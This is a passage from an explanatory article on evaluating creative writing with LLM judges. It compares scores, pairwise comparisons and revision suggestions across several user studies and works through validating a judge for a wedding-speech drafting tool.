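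Seeing fragments didn't help participants find more problems in the stories and adverts themselves. They found 2.7 on average, compared with 3.6 with overall explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. But they felt better able to fix the problems they found, rating their confidence at 5.1 out of 7 compared with 3.0. With whole texts, they tended to notice broad faults such as weak logic, which are harder to fix. They tended to lose sight of structure and coherence when reading fragments. A judge that comments on fragments might catch the "wave of sadness" in the garage story but miss that the sisters' quarrel leads nowhere.

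Evalet still rated each fragment good or bad and calculated an overall score from the share rated good. It proposed no revisions, so the study didn't compare scores with suggestions. Most participants said they used scores to decide which texts to open, often picking those with 0% or 100%. They were also checking a model's writing, and people may react differently to comments on their own writing.

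### Scores with reasons and revisions

Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, tested feedback that did include revisions. They had 48 university students revise short argumentative essays by learners of English, using one of three kinds of feedback from GPT-4.1. Some saw a score out of 100 and a general comment. Others saw a rubric with a score for each criterion. The rest used iRULER, which showed the same rubric but let them click on a level to read why the essay had or hadn't reached it. They could also ask for edits to bring the essay up to that level, then accept or reject each one. Students without iRULER could still ask a chatbot for revisions.

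An overall score can hide a lot even when it comes from a rubric. In an example from the study, a draft gets 3 out of 5 for clarity, engagement and fit with the brand, but only 2 for creativity. Creativity counts for 20% of the total, and the other criteria count for 25%, 30% and 25%. The overall score is:

(25 × 3 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 25 × 3) / 5 = 56

A writer who sees only an overall score of 56 can't tell that creativity is the weakest part, or that raising it one level would add just four points.

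These are the average results for the essays:

| | Score and general comment | Rubric scores | iRULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement, scored without the rubric (points out of 100) | 16.1 | 19.2 | 26.7 |
| Improvement, scored with the rubric (points out of 100) | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Helpfulness, rated by students (−3 to 3) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Students who used iRULER improved their essays the most and found the feedback most helpful. Their advantage over students who got only rubric scores was clear when the researchers measured quality without the rubric, but not when they used it. Students didn't feel significantly more in control with iRULER. Afterwards, the students revised a new essay without AI help. Those who had used iRULER improved the most over their own unaided revision at the start, so they may have learned something they could reuse.

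A language model scored the revised essays, so the results could partly reflect how well students had learned what a model scores highly. This is less of a concern because two English tutors marked half of the essays, and their total scores agreed closely with the rubric-based judge's (weighted kappa of 0.88). The study also can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the revisions, because iRULER offered both. Every student saw a score, so the results support adding suggestions to scores more than replacing scores with suggestions.

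Some comments help explain why a score can frustrate people. One student who received a score and a general comment made changes, saw the score stay the same, and felt like giving up. But a student who got suggestions from iRULER complained that the revisions kept getting longer without adding any content.

In a second experiment, 36 people used the same three kinds of feedback to design their own rubrics. They rated iRULER at 2.3 for helpfulness, a score with a general comment at 1.7, and rubric scores alone at 1.1. Breaking a score into smaller scores may therefore do little to satisfy people who want to know the reasons for it. But one participant found the overall score very helpful because it showed her immediately where she stood.

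### Do suggestions improve the work?

People may like feedback that doesn't help them, so it also matters whether their work improves. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in an economics course at the University of Michigan. Eleven teaching assistants commented on essay drafts by 354 students, and the students then revised their drafts. Each teaching assistant worked alone on one assignment and used a tool called FeedbackWriter on the other.

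For each criterion in the rubric, FeedbackWriter used GPT-4o to find the relevant sentences, judge whether the essay met the criterion, and draft a comment. The assistant could adopt the draft, edit it or ignore it, and students saw only what the assistant chose to send. One student called two goods "substitutes", but the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". An assistant adopted the AI's comment and added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" Without this hint, the student might have thought the essay already met the criterion.

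When assistants used FeedbackWriter, students' revised essays scored about five percentage points higher, after adjusting for the quality of the first draft and other factors. This moderate effect would move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 70th percentile. But students did no better on a later test of the same economics material, and the assistants saved no time.

Both groups received written comments, so the trial shows the benefit of helping people write comments, not of replacing scores with comments. Part of the benefit may have come from the amount of feedback, since assistants gave an average of 15.1 comments with FeedbackWriter and 7.5 without it on the first drafts of one assignment. GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same procedure it used to assess them for feedback. It agreed with a human expert on about 85% of 2,100 individual judgments, so its scores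 were a reasonable but imperfect measure.

The assistants overturned 11.3% of the AI's judgments about whether an essay met a criterion. They said the AI tended to be too strict, but several preferred this to leniency because they could dismiss a false fault more easily than they could find a missed one. MagicSchool's analysts, however, were overwhelmed by false alarms. Mistaken flags may have bothered the assistants less because they had to read every essay anyway, so checking a flag added little work.

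Work can also improve in one respect without improving in others. In *VizCrit* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 36 people, nearly all with little or no design experience, revised a flawed poster with one of three kinds of feedback. Some read general textbook advice. Others saw markings on their own poster that drew attention to features such as alignment and spacing. The rest saw markings that identified specific problems and showed how to fix them. Fixed rules generated the markings, so the study tests forms of feedback, not LLM judges. These are the average results:

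| | Textbook advice | Markings without fixes | Markings with fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design problems left in the poster | 1.92 | 1.54 | 0.75 |
| Participants' ratings on a creativity questionnaire (out of 100) | 65 | 72 | 83 |
| Experts' ratings of the poster's creativity (out of 10) | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Gain on a test of design principles (points) | 0.33 | 0.73 | 1.04 |

People given specific fixes left fewer design problems in their posters than people given textbook advice, and they rated their tool higher on a questionnaire about how well it supports creative work. Some of the difference in ratings may reflect how much they liked the tool. The experts, who were members of the research team, didn't find these posters more creative. They gave the highest average creativity rating to people who had only textbook advice, although with 12 people per group this could be chance. The differences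 on the test of design principles could also be chance. The researchers had expected specific fixes to harm learning but found no sign of this.

People who received specific fixes acted immediately on 82% of the feedback they viewed, compared with 42% for people who saw markings without fixes. Acting on the fixes was probably sensible much of the time, since the researchers scored a sample of them at 89% for accuracy. But one participant made a title larger, saw that the warning remained, and prepared to enlarge it again without asking whether the tool was right. A participant who saw only markings faced a similar situation and decided she was satisfied with her title. Following the tool usually helps with a poster that has clear faults, but the same habit would replace the writer's judgment with the tool's on something like the ending of a story, where the fault itself may be a matter of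 taste.

### Comments and grades together

Showing a score alongside suggestions may make the suggestions less useful. In a 1988 school experiment, the psychologist Ruth Butler compared pupils who received written comments, grades, or both. Pupils who received only comments generally did better on later tasks, and showed more interest in them, than pupils who received grades with or without comments. This may be because a grade turns pupils' attention from the task to how they compare with others.

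Butler studied children who received comments written by people, so the result may not apply to adults revising with software. The newer studies don't settle the question. No group in the iRULER experiment received reasons and revisions without a score. In the economics course, students saw a provisional score on their first drafts. After controlling for draft quality, the researchers found no clear relationship between that score and the quality of the revisions, but this doesn't show what students would have done without a score. The teachers who used CyberScholar disagreed about whether its stars motivated students or distracted them from the comments.

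A writer could avoid the possible distraction by reading the comments first and asking for a score only when deciding whether the story is finished, but none of these studies tested that order.

### Suggestions also contain judgments

A suggestion, like a high score, can mislead through what it omits. When a judge marks the "wave of sadness", the mark implies that this sentence most needs attention and that the other three are acceptable. The writer can inspect the first judgment but may never notice the second. One of the teaching assistants in Michigan worried that she might skip over something the AI had wrongly approved.

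A tool that always makes suggestions also can't show a writer when to stop revising. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of graduate students' academic English, language models found problems in every piece of writing, while human assessors sometimes had no comments. If a model finds three faults in every paragraph, the writer learns little from them about whether a particular paragraph needs work. A score would be more informative, as long as it varied between paragraphs.

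Suggestions may also be too vague or too insistent. Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, built a tool called Writor that praises, criticises and asks questions about a draft but tries not to write any text for the student to copy. They based it on the methods of university writing centres, where tutors help students revise their own work. Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers tried it and rated its feedback 3.0 out of 5 for overall helpfulness. Of the eleven people interviewed afterwards, two found some comments too general and three found some too specific. One tutor said she would feel "pressured" to make a change because the tool had highlighted a passage, even though it left the decision to her.

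The reviewers generally considered Writor better than other AI tools but not as good as instructors or writing-centre tutors. They made these comparisons from general experience, without seeing different kinds of feedback on the same draft. Many liked that it left the writing to the student. Students didn't take part in the study, and they may want something different. In the poster study, several novices wanted the tool to do more, and one suggested a button that would apply a design principle automatically.

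People also disagree about who gives the best comments. *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026) asked computer science students to compare comments from a large language model, a small one and a person. In one group, 61% preferred the small model's comments, 24% the person's and 15% the large model's. In another, all seven students who responded preferred their instructor's. The researchers suggest that human markers with tight deadlines tended to write short summaries instead of detailed guidance. If so, students who prefer AI comments may be responding to greater detail rather than better judgment.

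### When people want a verdict

The best evidence that some users want verdicts comes from people who test AI products. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) asked 15 practitioners at IBM to set up LLM judges for summaries, emails and answers to customers' questions. Each tried pointwise scoring, which the researchers call direct assessment, and pairwise comparison, which produced a ranking.

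Seven participants preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison, and four said it depended on the task or that they would combine the two. Those who preferred direct assessment liked its clarity and the control it gave them. One pointed out that a ranking always has a winner, even when every output is bad. Those who preferred comparison found it easier for loosely defined qualities. One gave the example of a summary, whose "goodness" is hard to describe in a rubric.

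These results don't show that practitioners would choose a score over suggestions, because both methods produced verdicts and suggestions weren't an option. Participants also found the explanations more helpful in direct assessment, but the tool made explanations easier to see in that mode. Still, the participants' reasons make sense for their job. A developer choosing one of five models can't use 500 suggested edits until something turns them into a decision. Even novices sometimes want a verdict on taste, and one person in the poster study asked for "a visual appeal score".

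Suggestions don't rank work, because the number of suggestions is a poor measure of how serious the faults are. Evalet can turn detailed judgments into a ranking by scoring each piece on the share of its fragments rated good. In a separate test on pairs of chatbot responses, this method agreed with people's preference 80% of the time, compared with 76% when the same model gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5. The 1-to-5 scores sometimes tied when both responses were poor, while the fragment ratings showed which one had more faults.

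This method is weak because it counts every fragment equally. Suppose one version of the garage story has six good fragments out of eight rated, and another has seven out of ten. The first version gets 75% and the second 70%. But if one of the first version's two bad fragments is an ending that ruins the story, most readers would probably prefer the second. The developer could give the ending more weight, but would then have to decide how much.

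## How should subjective and creative work be evaluated?

An evaluation should start from the decision that someone has to make, because a judge that is good enough for one decision may be useless for another. Consider a company whose tool drafts wedding speeches. A best man called Owen types in some names, a few stories, how long he has to speak and what he mustn't mention, and the tool writes a draft. The company and Owen face four different decisions:

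| Decision | What it requires | Suitable format |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new version of the tool write better than the old one? | How often readers prefer each version | Pairwise comparison, checked against human readers |
| Can this draft go to the customer? | A yes or no | Rules, then a pass/fail verdict on serious faults |
| Which drafts should training make more likely? | A number for every draft | Scores from a judge or reward model, with people reading samples of what the trained model writes |
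| How could Owen improve his speech? | Something he can accept or reject | Suggestions without an overall score |

The company needs scores because it has thousands of drafts to deal with, but Owen has only one speech and will give it whether it gets a 6 or an 8.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) warns that statistical methods such as Elo, the chess rating system, can turn judges' verdicts into a neat ranking that doesn't reflect what people prefer. The company should therefore publish the win rate and its margin of error next to any ranking of the tool's versions.

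A judge that decides whether a draft can go out should be strict here, because passing a bad draft does much more harm than failing a good one. The tool can write another draft if a good one fails, but Owen may read aloud a bad one that mentions the groom's former fiancée. MagicSchool's judges, by contrast, had to become more lenient because every flag took up an analyst's time.

Netflix runs a strict gate of this kind. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026) summarises Netflix's account of a test in which a model wrote hundreds of thousands of short recommendations a week, each telling a viewer why they might like a film. A judge passed or failed each one, with reasons the writing model could use to revise it. Netflix discards doubtful recommendations. People re-score about 300 a week, and any change to the judge's criteria needs human approval. Netflix hasn't published figures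 on how much the recommendations affected viewing.

Training is the riskiest use of a judge because the model learns the judge's mistakes. People still have to read the trained model's output, even when the rubrics are built from expert writing.

### Checking a wedding speech

Owen has five minutes, or about 650 words. A program can count the words, check that every name matches the spelling in his notes, and search for the name of the former fiancée. These checks cost almost nothing and give the same answer every time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for choosing judges to evaluate an AI dental hygiene coach. The procedure also leaves anything with a known right answer to code, and uses a judge only for qualities that a rubric can define.

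Rules won't catch everything. The phrase "third time lucky" could refer to the groom's past without naming anyone, and a program that checks names won't detect an invented story. A language model could list every claim in the draft that it can't find in the notes. Owen could then confirm or delete each one, since only he knows, for example, whether the canoe sank.

No rule can measure style, so the company has both versions of its tool draft speeches from the same 1,000 sets of notes. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and human readers compare 200 of the pairs. Wedding guests would be suitable readers for judging whether a speech is funny, but only Owen can tell whether it sounds like him. The company could also offer each customer two drafts and record which one they choose.

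The company also has to decide who writes the criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria from experts, ordinary users and five language models in nutrition and maths teaching. The experts' criteria focused on facts and on preventing lasting misconceptions, the users' on presentation and ease of use, and the models' on whether the output followed the immediate instructions. After seeing outputs, all three groups wrote more similar criteria because they based them on those outputs. The company should therefore ask a speechwriter and some recent wedding guests for criteria before they read any drafts, and again afterwards. If they write criteria only after reading the drafts, they may not think to ask for something that every draft lacks.

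Once the draft passes the checks, Owen needs suggestions. The tool might flag that the canoe story runs for 200 words before anyone reaches the water, and offer a shorter version. It might also prompt him to consider whether the bride's grandparents will know who "Gaz" is, which he can easily answer but the judge can't.

### Validating the judge

Suppose the judge agrees with the human readers on 70% of the 200 pairs. The 95% interval, which shows how far chance could have moved that figure, is approximately:

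0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.70 ± 0.064

The judge's real rate of agreement is therefore probably between 64% and 76%. A reader who needs six minutes to compare two speeches would need 20 hours to compare 200 pairs.

*Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, recommends only 30 to 50 examples rated by people. With 30 examples, 70% agreement between the judge and those people has a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 86%. That sample is large enough to identify a very bad judge, but too small to tell a useful judge from one barely better than guessing.

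The readers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts before giving their own. DeShong and colleagues propose this for the last stage of their procedure, which they haven't yet carried out. In that stage, they would also compare the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. Their earlier checks, which needed no experts, found answers that had been cut off and errors that only one judge reported. The company should also set aside some pairs that it never uses to adjust the judge's prompt, and repeat the test whenever the model behind the judge changes.

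In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing LLM judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google recommends running the judge several times on the same work, using more than one judge, and comparing the judge with human experts using measures that correct for chance, such as kappa. If experts pass 90% of drafts, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

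A judge comparing two speeches may change its verdict because they are equally good, so Google's advice to treat large swings in scores as a sign of an ambiguous rubric doesn't always apply. Google also suggests that comparing two models can reveal a decline in the quality of evaluation without immediate human review, but this works only if just one model gets worse. As DeShong and colleagues point out, judges that share a bias can agree and still be wrong.

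### Validating each criterion separately

A judge can match an expert well on one quality and hardly at all on another. Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, had a judge score patent applications from 1 to 10 on five criteria. They averaged five runs for each draft and compared the results with a patent attorney's scores for 22 drafts:

| Criterion | Correlation with the attorney | Average difference (judge minus attorney) |
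|---|---|---|
| Quality of the figures | 0.83 | +2.6 |
| How well the draft discloses the invention | 0.62 | +3.4 |
| Readiness to file | 0.21 | +1.6 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.1 |
| Resilience when the patent office examines it | 0.04 | +1.6 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.9 |

Despite an overall correlation of 0.72, the judge did poorly on the claims, which define what the patent protects. Its scores for the claims were close to the attorney's on average but were almost no help in identifying which drafts had stronger claims. For figures, its scores were far too high, but it ranked the drafts well. Subtracting 2.6 points would correct the figure scores, but no such adjustment would fix the ranking of the claims.

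With only one attorney and 22 drafts, the true values of the three weakest correlations could be as high as about 0.5. Even so, the wedding company should test humour, warmth and structure separately. If the judge matches readers only on structure, the company can use it to score structure and have people score humour and warmth.

### From the judge's win rate to the readers' preference

Suppose the judge picks the new version of the tool in 55% of the 1,000 pairs. Some of its verdicts are wrong, and random errors pull the win rate towards 50%, so readers' real preference for the new version is probably stronger. If the judge matches readers 70% of the time whichever version they prefer, the calculation is:

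readers' preference = (observed rate + accuracy − 1) / (2 × accuracy − 1)

= (0.55 + 0.70 − 1) / (2 × 0.70 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.40 = 62.5%

When the judge is weak, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the observed rate. At 54% accuracy, close to the average for judges on WritingPreferenceBench, the formula divides by only 0.08. An observed rate of 51% would then imply that readers prefer the new version 62.5% of the time, and 52% would imply 75%. Each percentage point of error in the observed rate moves the estimate by 12.5 points, so a sample of ordinary size can't give a reliable result with such a judge.

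The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever version is better. Suppose the new version writes longer speeches and the judge likes length. It might be right in 80% of the pairs where readers prefer the new version but only 60% of those where they prefer the old one. These figures still average 70%, but the calculation changes:

readers' preference = (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 37.5%

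The judge picks the new version in 40% of the pairs where readers prefer the old one, which is the 0.40. The same 55% win rate now means that most readers prefer the old version, so the company would be wrong to release the new one.

Large imbalances like this do occur, at least in pass/fail judgments. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test of how well 14 models judged feedback on faulty student programs. The models recognised more than 96% of correct feedback but were poor at catching incorrect feedback. The company should therefore calculate the judge's accuracy separately for pairs where readers preferred the old version and pairs where they preferred the new one.

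The judge may not be worth using for a single comparison between two versions. If readers prefer the new version in 125 of their 200 pairs, their choices alone give an estimate of 62.5%, with an interval of about 56% to 69%. The corrected estimate from the judge's 1,000 verdicts has a wider interval, about 54% to 71%, even if the judge is equally accurate for both versions. With 10,000 verdicts, the interval narrows to about 58% to 67%. A judge with 70% accuracy is therefore most useful when the company has very many pairs, or wants to compare many versions and has reason to think the judge's accuracy stays the same across them.

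### Scoring a batch to one person's standard

An editor at the company might want to score a batch of speeches by her own standards, which she can't fully describe in advance. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a tool for this kind of problem. Before building it, the researchers watched 12 practitioners try to correct a model's scores by chatting with it. The practitioners often couldn't put what they wanted into words, and small requests altered scores they hadn't meant to change. One wanted to cap essays under 5,000 characters at a score of 5, but had no way to enforce the rule.

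Attune first has GPT-4.1 compare a sample of pairs, picking a winner or calling a tie for each and listing its reasons. An ordinary program then looks for the set of scores that contradicts the fewest of these verdicts, counting a contradicted tie twice as much as a contradicted win.

Suppose the model prefers the canoe speech to the school speech, the school speech to the airport speech, and the airport speech to the canoe speech. No set of scores can match all three preferences. On a scale of 1 to 3, giving the canoe speech a 3, the school speech a 2 and the airport speech a 1 contradicts only the last preference, and two other arrangements also contradict only one.

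Attune also merges the reasons from the comparisons into a list of criteria, such as "tells a specific story", and checks every speech against each one. It then looks for combinations of criteria that are common at one score and rare at others, and shows them to the editor as rules. The editor can see, for example, that most speeches that scored 3 tell a specific story and stay under 650 words.

She can correct the scores by dragging a speech to a different score, changing a rule, or adding or removing a criterion. Attune must keep any score she sets. If she gives the airport speech a 3, only one of the arrangements that contradict a single verdict is still possible, so the canoe speech gets a 2 and the school speech a 1. She can also ask for a certain spread of scores, but other corrections can override that preference.

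Chopra and colleagues tested Attune against a method that automatically improves a scoring prompt. Both received the same information, taken from experts' scores or scoring guides. The table shows how often each matched the experts' scores exactly, with the improved prompt first and Attune second:

| Information provided | Severity of injuries | Persuasiveness of essays | Relevance of products |
|---|---|---|---|
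| Task description only | 36% / 60% | 12% / 18% | 54% / 56% |
| One example for each score | 46% / 63% | 31% / 43% | 54% / 57% |
| How many items should get each score | 44% / 58% | 46% / 61% | 52% / 64% |
| Full scoring rules | 78% / 86% | 41% / 58% | 56% / 62% |

Attune did better every time, but essays remained difficult, and they were the closest of the three tasks to creative work. Even with full rules, it missed the exact score on 42% of essays, though some of these scores may have been off by only one point. A real user's corrections may also be less consistent than the ones in this test.

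Eight experts in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation then used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. On average, they rated both the quality of the scores and their sense of control 4 out of 5. One expert noticed that essays about the harms of computers got a 7 while essays about the benefits got an 8, a bias that would have been hard to spot by reading one essay at a time. But the study had no comparison group, and each expert scored only three to eight items themselves, far too few to validate the results. Being able to make corrections may also have increased the experts' trust, as it did in the older experiments with forecasts.

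The experts also disagreed about how to combine criteria. A surgeon wanted the importance of one symptom to depend on others, while a teaching assistant wanted to add and subtract points. Chopra and colleagues caution that the criteria come from the model's stated reasons for its choices, which may not be the real causes of those choices. They also warn that neat rules can make scores seem more objective than they are.

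Comparing pairs also takes a lot of work. The researchers say that Attune compares a quarter of all possible pairs, but their formula gives about half. For 100 speeches, that is between 1,240 and 2,525 comparisons. This may be worthwhile for an editor who wants a consistent house standard, but it wouldn't help Owen, who has only one speech.

### Panels, trained judges and people

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is then right this often:

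0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

If two of the three judges always give the same verdict, they outvote the third every time, and the panel's accuracy falls back to 70%. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) therefore recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

The evidence on panels is mixed. DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human raters better than one large judge. But DataRobot's *Judging judges* describes a test in which majority votes of three or five judges were no more accurate than a single judge at checking answers. A panel also multiplies the cost, so the company should use its own 200 pairs to check whether the extra judges improve agreement with readers.

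A cheaper judge may be just as good. Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a combination of bias-reduction techniques, agreed with the reference verdicts 71.0% of the time and cost about $10 per 10,000 judgments. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same techniques reached 69.5% and cost about $150. Both models date from 2025, but the comparison is a reason to test cheap judges before paying for expensive ones. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool for stress-testing judges, cites recent studies in which a simple grader with a rubric did as well as more complex methods.

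Training a reward model takes much more data. LitBench's models needed more than 43,000 pairs, and what they learned about Reddit users' taste hardly carried over to professional writers. The wedding company could eventually collect enough choices from its customers to train its own model, but it should try a better prompt first. *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) improved GPT-5.4's accuracy as a judge by changing the prompt and the way verdicts were combined, without further training.

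A pass/fail verdict with a written critique is often more useful than a score for deciding whether a draft is ready to use. *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results* (Willison, 2024) describes a method developed by Hamel Husain. One expert decides whether each output achieved its purpose and explains why, in enough detail for a new employee to understand. For example, a speechwriter might fail a wedding speech because a joke about the groom's hair comes straight after a tribute to his late mother. The developer then puts these verdicts and critiques in the judge's prompt and revises the prompt until the judge's verdicts match the expert's.

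Husain argues that nobody knows what separates a 3 from a 4 on a rating scale, and that different people use such scales differently. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* also recommends pass/fail labels for subjective work, because people and models tend to bunch their scores in the middle or inflate them. But pass/fail labels can't show which of two acceptable speeches is better. Relying on one expert makes the standard consistent, but it means the company adopts that person's taste. The expert should be able to mark a draft as doubtful, because forced verdicts hide cases where either answer would be reasonable.

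Another option is to let the judge handle clear cases and send uncertain ones to people. One simple sign of uncertainty is that the verdict changes when the two speeches swap places. In one earlier study, judges did no better than guessing on such pairs. If the verdict changed on 300 of the company's 1,000 pairs, readers would need 30 hours to decide them. Much of that time would probably be wasted, because many of these pairs would be nearly equal in quality and the readers would disagree too.

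The company would do better to have people review the cases where a mistake would be serious, such as a joke that might humiliate the bride. They should also check a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts, because these can still be wrong. If 5% of a random sample of 300 verdicts are mistaken, the real error rate is probably between about 2.5% and 7.5%. That is precise enough to detect a large drop in accuracy from one month to the next.

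### Measuring suggestions

Agreement with human scores can't show whether Owen's suggestions were good. The company could instead measure which suggestions people accept, whether readers prefer the revised speeches, and whether the speeches become too similar. None of the suggestion studies described earlier measured all three.

Acceptance is the easiest to measure and the easiest to misread, because a tool can get a high rate by suggesting only trivial changes or by pushing suggestions until people give in. To test whether people choose carefully, the company could ask volunteers to revise practice speeches and include some suggestions that a speechwriter considers harmful, such as replacing the canoe story with a line about friendship. If volunteers accept 70% of the good suggestions, accepting only 15% of the harmful ones would mean they are using their judgment, while accepting 60% would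 mean they are mostly following the tool.

To find out whether the suggestions improve speeches, the company needs to compare speeches revised with the suggestions to speeches revised for the same length of time without them. Comparing only first drafts with revisions would overstate the suggestions' effect. In the patent study, a model's drafts rose from 5.43 to 6.71 on the judge's scale when the judge's critique guided the revisions. But drafts also rose to 6.33 when the model was told only to improve them, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on the critique. The same judge wrote the critiques and gave the scores, and Koike-Akino and colleagues warn that a higher score from the judge doesn't show that an expert would see an improvement.

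Human readers should therefore compare the two sets of revised speeches without knowing which is which. If they prefer the speech revised with suggestions in 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the company would need more pairs to be confident of a benefit. The company should also ask the speakers which version they prefer, because guests may prefer a polished speech that no longer sounds like the speaker.

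Both of these measures could look excellent while the speeches grow more alike. If the tool suggests the same opening joke to every best man, each speech may get better, but readers who compare two versions of one speech won't see the repetition. To detect it, the company has to compare many speeches and count how often they share jokes, phrases or structures before and after revision.

It could also remove the names from each speech and ask readers to pick out the right couple's notes from five sets. Readers would be right 20% of the time by guessing. If they match 90% of the speeches correctly before revision and 65% afterwards, the suggestions have probably removed some of the details specific to each couple.
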